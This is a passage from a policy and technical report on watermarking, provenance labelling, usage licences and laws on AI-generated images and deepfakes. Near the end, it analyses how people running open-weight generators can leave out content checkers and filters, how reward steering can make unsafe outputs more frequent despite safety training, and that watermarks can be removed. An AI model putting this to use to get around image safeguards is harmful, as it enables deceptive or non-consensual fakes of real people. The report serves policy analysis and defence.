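| YouTube | Its own AI tools, C2PA and an internal system | 5 of 8 |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). TikTok and YouTube both say they use C2PA, but neither labelled the OpenAI files, which had valid C2PA records. X labelled them, although it names no detection method.

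The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and examined the files again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still read. TikTok consistently added new C2PA data about its own AI labels, and some YouTube files also contained C2PA data.

All of these files came from AI tools, so the test did not measure how often a camera's signed record survives. But the same processing would probably remove many of those records too, so someone who wants to verify a photograph from social media will usually need to ask the photographer for the original file.

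## Transparency: watermarks and labelling laws

A provenance record is stored alongside the image in its file, and platforms often remove it when they process an upload. A watermark is a hidden signal in the image itself, so it is more likely to survive. The European Union, California and China now require companies to mark what their generators produce. These rules are much easier to enforce against a company that runs a hosted service than against a person who steers a downloaded model at home.

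### Three places to put a watermark

Watermarking the finished picture is the most flexible option because it works with any generator. One neural network hides a message by making small changes across the pixels, and another recovers it later. Developers train the two together so that the message stays readable and the changes stay too small to see. However, according to *Gaussian Shading* (2024), altering a finished picture lowers its quality.

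Developers can instead build the mark into the generator's decoder. Stable Signature, a method from 2023, retrains the decoder until an already trained reading network finds the same message in every image the decoder produces. The decoder then adds the mark during ordinary generation, without a separate step. This method requires extra training, and because each decoder embeds one fixed message, a company that wanted a different message for each customer would have to train a decoder for each.

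The mark can also go into the starting noise, which leaves the generator's weights alone. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) describes the best-known version:

1. The sampler draws random noise and computes its Fourier transform, which describes the array as a mixture of waves, from broad to fine.
2. It overwrites a set of rings near the centre of the transform, where the broad waves are, with a secret pattern called the key.
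3. It converts the result back into an ordinary array and generates the picture as usual.
4. To check a picture later, the model's owner runs the generator backwards to estimate the noise it came from, and compares the rings with the key.

The comparison uses

distance = average over the rings of |key − recovered value|

and a small distance means that the picture probably carries the mark. Rings are a sensible shape because turning a picture also turns its transform, and a ring looks the same after a turn. The example pictures include some that the researchers had turned upside down, blurred or made much brighter. Running a generator backwards takes many network evaluations, however, while a reading network for finished pixels needs only one pass.

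A Tree-Ring watermark carries no message, so a detector can only tell whether it is present. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a successor, RingID, that puts different patterns in separate channels of the noise so that one system can tell many keys apart.

Because the starting noise determines much of a picture's layout, restricting the noise also restricts the pictures. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) reports lower quality and less variety with Tree-Ring. Gaussian Shading, from the paper of that name, uses the hidden bits to decide which part of the bell curve each number in the noise comes from. In the same comparison, pictures marked this way were noticeably more alike than unmarked ones, because their starting noise always came from one region of the space of possible arrays.

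*An Undetectable Watermark* instead uses noise that looks completely random to anyone without the key. "Undetectable" here means that, without the key, no practical test can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. This also protects quality, because any visible loss of quality would distinguish the marked pictures.

People can remove watermarks of every kind, so a missing mark does not show that a picture is real.

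### How many bits have to match

A mark that is present is much stronger evidence, provided the reader rarely finds one by accident. Suppose the hidden message has 48 bits. Given an unmarked photograph, the reading network still outputs 48 ones and zeros, and each agrees with the expected message half the time by luck. The chance that at least 40 agree is

[C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00000165

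where C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits agree. That is about 1.7 in a million. In the last section's example, a detector wrongly flagged 495 of 9,900 real photographs. A watermark reader with this threshold would most likely flag none of them.

A stricter threshold flags fewer unmarked pictures by chance but misses more marked ones, because compression and resizing flip some of their bits. The table assumes that each bit in a marked picture survives independently, with a probability of either 90% or 80%.

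| Bits that must match | Unmarked pictures flagged | Marked pictures caught, 90% survival | Marked pictures caught, 80% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | 1 in 2,800 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 40 of 48 | 1 in 605,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 44 of 48 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 47% | 2.5% |

A platform that checked 100 million unmarked photographs a day with the 40-bit threshold would wrongly flag about 165 of them. If the reader compared every picture with the messages of 1,000 customers, the chance of an accidental match would rise to about 1 in 600 per picture. These figures assume that the reader's errors on ordinary photographs behave like coin tosses. A real network may be biased on some bits, so its developers have to measure the false-alarm rate on a large collection of photographs rather than rely on the formula alone.

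### SynthID

Google's SynthID is the largest watermarking deployment that researchers have described in detail. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that one network adds the mark to finished pictures and another reads it. Google chose this approach because it works with any generator. Because every picture has to go through this extra step, the step must meet strict limits on visible damage and running time. By October 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

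At that scale, besides building the network, the developers had to decide what counts as a positive result and when the watermark reader should return no verdict, which is useful when a picture is neither clearly marked nor clearly unmarked. They treat the watermark as one tool alongside C2PA records and reverse image search.

Other companies have also adopted SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Wider adoption lets SynthID's detector identify more generated pictures, because a detector recognises only the watermarks it was trained to read. A negative result does not rule out that a picture came from a generator without SynthID. A FLUX model running on someone's gaming computer will usually be such a generator.

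### How steering affects a watermark

Reward steering should not affect a watermark added to the finished pixels, because the watermark is added after the last denoising step. A watermark built into the decoder should also survive, since steering does not change the decoder's weights. Steering can conflict with a watermark placed in the starting noise, because both techniques set the values of that noise.

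ReNO and Ψ-Sampler change the starting noise to raise the reward, and *CARINOX* (2025) combines this kind of refinement with a search over several noises. According to *ShapeMark* (2026), most noise watermarks tie their message to individual noise values or to the ranges those values fall in. Changing these values could therefore damage the message. Best-of-N avoids this problem if every candidate noise carries the watermark, because it chooses among the noises without changing them.

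A service that wanted both could limit the search to changes that preserve the message. For example, if the message were in the signs of the numbers, the search could change only their sizes, although this would give it fewer options for finding a good picture.

Steering during denoising creates a separate difficulty for detecting a watermark in the starting noise. The detector recovers that noise by running the generator backwards, which retraces an ordinary sampling run. Guided steps or fresh noise take the picture off that route, so the recovered noise may match the starting noise less closely. No known study has measured how well noise watermarks survive reward steering. A service can avoid this problem by marking the finished picture instead.

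A watermark reader is itself a scoring program, so it can also supply the reward. The score might be

reward = Σ log(probability the reader gives to the correct value of bit i)

which is highest when the reader is sure of the whole message. *OptMark* (2025) comes closest to this. It writes a message of several bits into a picture by optimizing during sampling, with no change to the generator. *ONRW* (2026) applies a related idea to a picture that already exists: it works out a noise that would produce the picture, then optimizes that noise until the picture carries the mark. The optimization includes simulated damage, so that the message survives ordinary processing.

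Selection alone would not be feasible. By the calculation above, best-of-N would need about 605,000 unmarked pictures on average to find one that matched 40 of 48 bits, which would cost roughly $9,000 at the hosted price of 1.5 cents each. The gradient makes the task feasible because it can be used to improve the match on every bit at once. Neither paper tests a watermark reward together with a reward for layout or visual appeal, a combination that a service would need to steer and mark images in the same run.

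### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives separate duties to providers, who put an AI system on the market, and to deployers, who use one in a professional capacity. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a law firm's summary of the final guidelines, points out that the article does not limit what anyone may generate.

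Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read and recognise as AI-made or AI-altered. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. They need not mark the results of standard editing help, or changes that do not substantially alter the original. The guidelines give minor cropping and format conversion as examples. Removing the parked vehicles from the shopfront photograph described earlier would presumably still require marking. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

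Deployers who produce a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The disclosure must be clearly visible by the time viewers first see the picture. Deployers must label the picture even if it already carries the provider's hidden mark. For artistic, satirical and fictional works, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

The guidelines define a deepfake broadly, as content whose subject is plausibly real and which the audience could take as genuine. A talking animal would not count because it is not plausibly real. Whether the maker intended to deceive anyone is irrelevant, and photorealism is not decisive. The Act's own definition covers places and events as well as people, so a fake picture of smoke above a city office block could count even if it shows nobody.

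Many people who spread fakes fall outside these duties because personal, non-professional use does not make someone a deployer. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that platforms that only host other people's content are generally not deployers either. However, under the draft guidelines Garina discusses, an individual who publicly spreads a deepfake about a matter of public interest might still have to disclose it.

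A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months to introduce machine-readable marking, a period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the delay never covered the duty to label deepfakes. Nobody has to label deepfakes they published before August.

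On 2 December, the EU also began banning AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, extends it to systems that were not built for this purpose but foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards.

### The code of practice

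The law specifies what marking must achieve but not which technique to use. A voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, adds detail. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting through three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants.

According to the code, no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements, so providers who sign it must put at least two kinds of machine-readable mark on a picture, typically signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), the news industry's body for metadata standards, explains that signatories must also keep the marks on pictures that users upload for editing, as far as technically feasible, and that their terms must forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata.

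Journalists need a tool to detect a watermark, so providers must offer a way to check for their own marks, in principle free of charge. Smaller providers may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use, but fact-checkers, researchers, the media and the authorities always get free access. At present, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try each company's tool in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detection tools work together. Freshfields lists several ways to do this, including a shared tool and a public "signpost" in the picture that indicates which tool to use.

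The code does not require providers to identify pictures that have lost their marks. Detectors that look for other traces of AI generation are optional because they are not yet reliable enough. This is consistent with their poor results on circulating fakes, described in the last section.

The European Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the list. They must still obey Article 50 if they offer systems in the EU, but have to show by other means that their marking is good enough.

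### Downloadable models

These rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models, which most reward steering depends on. Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act, but Article 2 expressly keeps them subject to Article 50. This still leaves a gap, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and not to models as such. A company that builds an app around downloaded weights is the app's provider and must mark its output, but someone who runs the same weights at home with a steering script has put nothing on the market and so has no such duty.

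One remedy is to train the watermark into the weights before release, so that it comes with the files. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* notes that the first draft of the code suggested this. When a later draft looked likely to drop the idea, WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters to keep it. It argued that without a built-in watermark, private and informal use of open weights would involve no duty at any stage, and that no downstream rule could close the gap. The final code kept the measure only in a softer form.

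WITNESS is right about the structure of the problem, though a built-in watermark would be useful mostly for images made by casual users. It could still be worthwhile, because many people who post misleading pictures have probably never thought about watermarks, and a mark they didn't know about would help fact-checkers.

Model developers can sign the code voluntarily, and Black Forest Labs has signed both sections. Regulators can then easily check how the company marks pictures made on its hosted service. Whether a picture made on someone's own graphics card is marked depends on the files and settings they use.

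### California puts a duty on the download site

California takes a different approach to the same gap. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the state's plan in three steps: label all AI-generated content as fake, label much of the real content as real, and display those labels prominently online. The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect in early August 2026, covers the first step. On 30 September, the state rewrote much of the act through SB 1000, a bill that took effect immediately.

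The original Act covered only providers with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in the state. Their pictures must carry a hidden disclosure, as far as this is technically feasible, with these details:

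- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the picture or only altered it

The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. They must still offer a free tool that checks for their own disclosures, but it no longer has to be an "AI detection tool". SB 1000 calls it a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the software can only find marks that somebody put there. TechInformed gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation for providers.

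If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer adds disclosures, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Providers do not have to search for such cases. This should work for business customers with contracts, but a provider has no practical way to identify someone who downloaded a model anonymously.

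A 2025 amendment, AB 853, matters more for those users. From 1 January 2027, it bars hosting sites from knowingly offering a generator that does not add the required disclosures to its output. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this covers any website that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, even for free. That seems to include model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

The rule's effect will depend largely on the word "knowingly" and on what counts as a system that places disclosures. Developers often put the watermark in a short program separate from the model weights. If a site offers both together but users can run the weights without the program, a court may have to decide whether the site has complied. The rule also cannot remove files that people have already downloaded.

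AB 853 also covers the other two steps. It requires large platforms to make provenance data visible to users from 2027 and imposes duties on camera makers from 2028.

### China makes the platform look

China's labelling rules are older and require more of platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September that year. Services that generate realistic pictures must add a visible label and write the provider's name or code and a content number into the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

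Platforms must then check each upload and sort it by the strength of the evidence that AI made it. If the metadata identifies the picture as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the picture, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of generation, it labels the picture as suspected. These three labels give viewers more information than a single label would, although the last one is only as reliable as the platform's detector.

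Users must also declare any AI-generated content they post, and the measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide labels. A user can ask a service for a picture without the visible label, but the service must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months. The record gives investigators a way to trace the person behind an unlabelled picture, but it somewhat reduces users' privacy.

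| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marking by older systems | August 2026; rewritten on 30 September | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | Required; the code asks for two kinds | Required, with set contents | Required in metadata |
| Visible label | Whoever deploys a deepfake | None required from providers | Generating service, platform and user |
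| Platforms | Mostly outside Article 50 | Large ones must show provenance data from 2027 | Must check uploads and label them |
| Downloadable models | Duties attach to systems built on them | Hosting sites may not knowingly offer unmarked systems from 2027 | Duties fall mainly on online services |

The chairs of the European group that worked on marking said their rules and California's are aligned, in a statement on the California State Senate's page *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. The rules are largely aligned on hidden marks, and a company could probably meet both sets with signed metadata and one good watermark. They differ most clearly on the visible label.

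### Whether companies and campaigns comply

Many image generators did not mark their images adequately before marking became compulsory. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and judged that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had adequate labels for deepfakes.

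The *Drowning in AI Slop* test described earlier had better results, with most of the files carrying some machine-readable sign of their origin. But it counted even ordinary metadata, which might not satisfy Article 50, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The grace period for older systems ended only three days ago, so there has been little opportunity to enforce the marking duty against most generators. Garina expects much to depend on how national authorities assess compliance, since there are no common tests for marking yet.

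Political advertising in the United States shows how rarely people disclose AI use voluntarily. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Some used AI only harmlessly, in place of stock footage, so the figure is not a count of deceptive fakes. The count covers only videos, but it is relevant to photographs because the decision to add a label is the same. Anonymous makers of fakes have even less reason to label their work than campaigns, which are identifiable organisations with lawyers and reputations.

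### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Labels affect belief in true content as well as false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". It arose because readers took a label about how the content was made as a hint about whether it was true. That reason would also apply to pictures, though people may react differently to them than to text headlines.

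Even viewers who believe a label may still be influenced by the picture. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the videos' influence, but some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. The effect could be weaker for still images, which are less vivid than a filmed confession.

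In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the EU's new icons much better when the icons included a written word such as "modified", according to Freshfields. The code offers deployers three icons: one for fully generated content, one for altered content, and a basic one that opens further details.

Labelling some fakes can make unlabelled ones more believable, which is the more serious problem for steered fakes. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe false headlines without warnings. This extra trust is partly reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are fake, and the platform labels 61 of them, the overall rate in the *Drowning in AI Slop* test. Of the 939 unlabelled pictures, 39 are fake, or about 4%, compared with 10% before labelling.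 But a fake made on a home computer, with no mark for the platform to find, would most likely be among those 39, and viewers would trust it more too.

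## Usage rules, licences and built-in safeguards

Usage rules are meant to stop people from making or posting harmful pictures, whereas labels and watermarks help viewers learn how a picture was made. Yoon and colleagues asked for guidelines on appropriate use but did not say who should write them. In practice, the companies that release image generators write most of them, as licence terms and acceptable use policies. Lawmakers have also banned a few uses, mainly sexual images of real people.

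### What the terms forbid

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* covers one of the generators that Jeon and Kim steered with RadAG, and binds anyone who uses or distributes the model or makes images with it. Users are "solely responsible" for their images. They must either run filters that prevent the creation or spread of "unlawful or infringing content" or review their images for such content before distributing them. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* give paying customers the same choice.

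This wording makes the duty depend on the law. A sexual fake of a real person is illegal in many places, so the filter or the review has to catch it. But a picture of smoke above an ordinary office block, posted with a false caption, may be legal even if it misleads thousands of people.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Stability AI, the company behind recent versions of Stable Diffusion, forbids sharing personal information without consent and using the company's technology to exploit children. The licence for its recent downloadable models makes the policy binding on people who run them at home. *Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause against sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. According to ConductAtlas, Stability may also cut off users who make realistic fakes of real people without consent, or who hide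 a picture's AI origin where this causes harm.

Some hosted services have broader rules on deception. The same site quotes Midjourney's ban on images for political campaigns and images that spread misinformation. According to the site, OpenAI prohibits impersonating real people or organisations in misleading ways.

| Terms | Who is bound | Deception and real people | How the company can enforce them |
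|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B licence | Anyone who uses or shares the model | Users must filter or review images for unlawful or infringing content | Legal action for breach of the licence |
| Stability AI policy | Users of its services and recent downloadable models | No sexual deepfakes without consent; limits on other realistic fakes of real people and on harmful deception | Ending access to its services; legal action over downloaded models |
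| Midjourney rules | Account holders | No campaign images, election influence or misinformation | Blocking requests and closing accounts |
| OpenAI rules | Account holders | No misleading impersonation | Blocking requests and closing accounts |

The last column matters most for reward steering. A hosted service handles every prompt and picture, so it can refuse a request or give evidence to the police. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was heavily criticised in early 2026 because Grok had altered photographs to undress people, including children. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, reports that police have since arrested a number of people for making child sexual abuse images with Grok, some after reports from X, the social network where Grok runs. xAI has begun suing users who it says evaded its blocks, and other people are suing xAI over the images.

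The developer of a downloadable model has no such records. It could sue someone for breaking the licence, but it would first have to find out who made the picture and which model they used.

Some open-weight models come with no usage rules. Black Forest Labs releases the smaller, 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that puts no limits on what users create. RadAG also works on this model, so someone could steer a current generator without agreeing to any rule about deception, although the law would still apply.

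### Gated downloads and hosting sites

A gated release requires people to identify themselves before they download a model. To download Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users must log in, agree to share their contact information, accept a non-commercial licence and acknowledge the company's usage policy. The company then has a list of people who have the files, and those people would find it harder to claim they did not know the rules. But the gate does not restrict what they do with the files afterwards, including passing on copies.

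Before release, Black Forest Labs also trained the model to resist harmful requests and then commissioned an outside test with about 2,800 prompts, according to its *FLUX.2 dev* model card. The test covered requests for child sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent, including attempts to make them by editing existing pictures. The model resisted these requests better than leading open-weight rivals did. The test is useful evidence of how the model responds to prompts, but it does not show how the model behaves when someone steers it or installs an adapter.

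Hosting sites can refuse to distribute adapters that reproduce real people. Civitai, a popular site for sharing adapters, banned them in May 2025. Such a ban affects people who want a ready-made adapter more than people who can train their own.

Marketplaces for finished pictures have related rules. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bars contributors from using the names of known real people in their prompts, titles or keywords. Adobe can easily check titles and keywords, but it would have more trouble finding out what prompt a contributor typed on their own computer.

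### Whether steering leaves safeguards in place

Ramesh and Mardani argue that noise trajectory search only samples from models that are already public, so the safeguards that come with those models "remain in place". One example they give is Stable Diffusion's content checker, which looks at each finished picture and filters out sexual or otherwise harmful ones. The checker would still block such a picture if somebody used their search to find it.

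This is right for a hosted service, where the company runs the checker after sampling ends and customers cannot turn it off. The checker works the same way whether the picture came from plain sampling, best-of-N or a long search over noises.

On a home computer, the argument works only if the user keeps the content checker. The checker is a separate program that runs after the generator, and the person running the weights can choose not to run it. The same is true of a prompt filter, a watermark added to the finished pixels or any safeguard that is just a step in sampling. The FLUX.2 dev repository, for example, includes filters for both prompts and finished pictures, but people who download it may not use them. Ramesh and Mardani's claim therefore applies to users who cooperate and has little bearing on the malicious users they discuss in the same passage.

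Safety training is harder to leave out because it changes the model's weights, which steering does not change. However, this training usually makes harmful pictures rare rather than impossible, and steering can make rare pictures more common. Safety training can therefore give less protection under steering than under plain sampling.

Ramesh and Mardani also warn that people could use their method to make deepfakes "tailored to evade detection". This warning is hard to reconcile with their reassurance, since a checker is a kind of detector. They did not test either claim.

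Even if nobody removes the checker, it does little about most of the fakes discussed in earlier sections, because it detects visible content such as nudity. A fake photograph of a peaceful protest contains no such content, and its harm comes from the false claim that the protest took place.

### Steering toward safer pictures

Developers can also use steering as a safeguard. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method from 2022, did this with a change to classifier-free guidance. Besides the usual predictions with and without the prompt, the network makes a third prediction for a written list of unwanted concepts. The sampler then uses

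prediction = (without prompt) + s · [(with prompt) − (without prompt) − m · ((unwanted) − (without prompt))]

where s is the guidance scale and m sets how strongly to avoid the unwanted concepts. As *SP-Guard* (2025) explains, the method raises this strength when the picture is heading toward an unwanted concept and otherwise turns it off.

Suppose that for one number in the array, the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt, 0.50 with it and 0.40 for the unwanted concepts, and that s is 4. Ordinary guidance gives 1.40. With m = 0.5, the result is 1.00, so the picture moves less in the direction shared by the prompt and the unwanted concepts. With m = 0, the result stays at 1.40, so harmless pictures should come out much as before. The main drawback is the third prediction, which raises the number of network evaluations per step from two to three.

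A weakness of this approach is that it relies on the generator's own idea of what the unwanted words mean. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance* uses a separate safety score instead, which makes it a form of reward steering. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the starting point is

∇ log p(x given prompt and safe) = ∇ log p(x given prompt) + ∇ log p(safe given x and prompt)

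Here x is the noisy array, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to x. The generator supplies the first term on the right. The second is the direction that makes a safe finished picture more likely. Estimating it directly would require a classifier trained at every noise level, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's method, so the researchers judge safety with existing programs, including NudeNet, which detects nudity, and CLIP.

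Their method also uses the gradient to adjust the arrays of numbers that represent the prompt, whereas most gradient methods adjust the noisy picture. The generator then continues with a slightly different description, which should lead to a safer picture while keeping the main meaning of the request. This presumably also lowers the risk of the artefacts described earlier, since the gradient never changes the noisy picture directly.

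Under the reward-tilted distribution, steering with a safety score could make unsafe pictures much rarer. Suppose a fifth of the pictures for some prompt are unsafe, and the scorer gives 1 to safe pictures and 0 to unsafe ones. Exact steering at strength β = 4 would reduce the unsafe share from 20% to about 0.5%, and β = 10 would reduce it to about one in 88,000.

But the scorer can be wrong. If a designer asks for a museum poster of classical sculpture, a nudity detector might mark 60% of the unsteered results as unsafe. Steering at β = 4 would cut such images to under 3% of the output, and the designer would mostly get clothed statues. The harm to ordinary images therefore depends on the subject, and an average over thousands of harmless prompts could look excellent even if a few kinds of lawful picture almost disappeared.

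Recent tests suggest that the average drawbacks of safety steering can be small. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes an algorithm that improves existing safety guidance, both the kind that acts on the noisy array and the kind that acts on the prompt. On standard safety benchmarks, it suppressed unsafe content more strongly than the methods it started from, preserved the quality of harmless pictures and remained efficient to run. These results make safety steering a reasonable choice for a hosted service, which can apply it to every picture. With open weights, safety steering, like the content checker, works only while the person running the model leaves it on.

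### Laws against sexual fakes

Laws can apply to what someone does with a picture, however they made it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real photographs or AI fakes. A prosecutor does not need to show whether the maker used steering, an adapter or a photo editor.

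The Act also requires websites and apps where users post content to provide a way to report such images and to remove them, along with any copies, within 48 hours, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice published by Hays Post (*FTC*, 2026). Victims can complain to the Commission if a platform fails to act. The Commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026.

The Act does not cover fake photographs of protests, accidents or clothed politicians. A different bill would let people report AI deepfakes for removal. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, although some senators wanted to resolve their concerns about free speech before a full vote.

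Minnesota went further and banned the tools. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026 and prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, claiming that the law violates free speech rights. A district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long to ask and had not shown irreparable harm.

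On 2 October, a federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold while xAI's lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI told the court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. The state says it passed the law to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like xAI's.

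The EU's ban on undressing tools, which began on 2 December, treats developers and users differently. The developer of a general-purpose system breaks the ban only if the system both lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably makes such images "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering output and detecting abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

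The phrase about technical modification matters for steering because somebody who writes new sampling code to get forbidden images has arguably modified the system significantly, so the generator's developer might not be responsible for the result. It is less clear whether leaving out a separate checker counts as a significant modification. If it doesn't, developers who rely only on a detachable filter would be in a weaker position than those who also build safety into the weights. Under the regulation, the way a developer releases a system, including as open source, affects which corrections are reasonable after someone gets around its safeguards. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

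Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited images. Like the labelling rule, though, the ban covers deployers, and the AI Act does not count people acting privately as deployers. It may therefore not cover someone who makes such images for personal reasons. Criminal law, which the Act leaves in force, can still apply to them.

### Whether the rules have reduced misuse

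There is little evidence on whether model licences, gated downloads or content checkers reduce harmful fakes. The best test would count such fakes before and after a rule took effect, and nobody appears to have done this for any of the three.

*Targeted and Ignored*, an October 2026 audit by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, shows how much harm remained under earlier EU rules. The audit searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or inappropriate candid photographs. It found that 50 members were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

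"Associated with" covers a wide range of cases. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were live on the sites. Pages about 22 members placed a link to an undressing tool directly beside the politician's biography or portrait. For 37 members, search engines still listed a page by name, but the images may have disappeared or never existed. Some members fell into more than one category. The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure to this industry, while the share of women members with live fakes was closer to 3%.

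The audit also offers some evidence that enforcement removes material. In 26 cases, search engines still listed records from websites that had been taken offline, for instance because the authorities had seized the domain. The pictures were gone, but search results still linked the members' names to the sites. The audit is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether the total amount of material rose or fell.

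Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's rules fail because they apply only after the harm is done, depend on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often run from outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility, and the new ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

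The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps is only three days old. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. This shows that the sites did not close voluntarily, but it is weak evidence of how enforcement will go. On the first day of the ban, Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the European Commission had demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop such apps from spreading.

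Pressure on app stores and payment companies could prevent much more harm than rules about reward steering, because undressing sites are easier to use. Their users need only a photograph and perhaps a payment, whereas steering requires running research code on an expensive graphics card. Such pressure would not stop someone with a downloaded generator and a steering script, who needs neither an app store nor a payment company.

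### The burden on lawful users

Broad rules are easier to enforce because companies don't have to judge each picture's intent, but they often forbid honest work too. Midjourney's ban on campaign images, taken literally, covers an accurate poster for a local candidate as well as a fake photograph of an opponent. Adobe's rule applies to the names of artists and fictional characters as well as real people, so a contributor with a clearly labelled caricature may have to sell it elsewhere.

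The same objection is more serious when a legislature writes the rule. In a July 2026 post on Techdirt, Masnick says undressing apps are bad and people should shun their users, but he calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad" and almost certainly unconstitutional. A penalty of $500,000 per violation could lead a cautious developer to block far more than the law forbids, including medical illustrations and figure drawing.

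The EU drafted its ban more narrowly to limit this problem. The ban does not cover images made with the person's explicit consent, cartoonish bodies or nude pictures that do not show an identifiable person. Doctors can also use AI for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent. Companies with general-purpose tools have to take reasonable precautions but do not have to guarantee that nobody will misuse the tools. These limits largely answer objections like Masnick's, though a small developer may not know what counts as reasonable until the guidelines are final.

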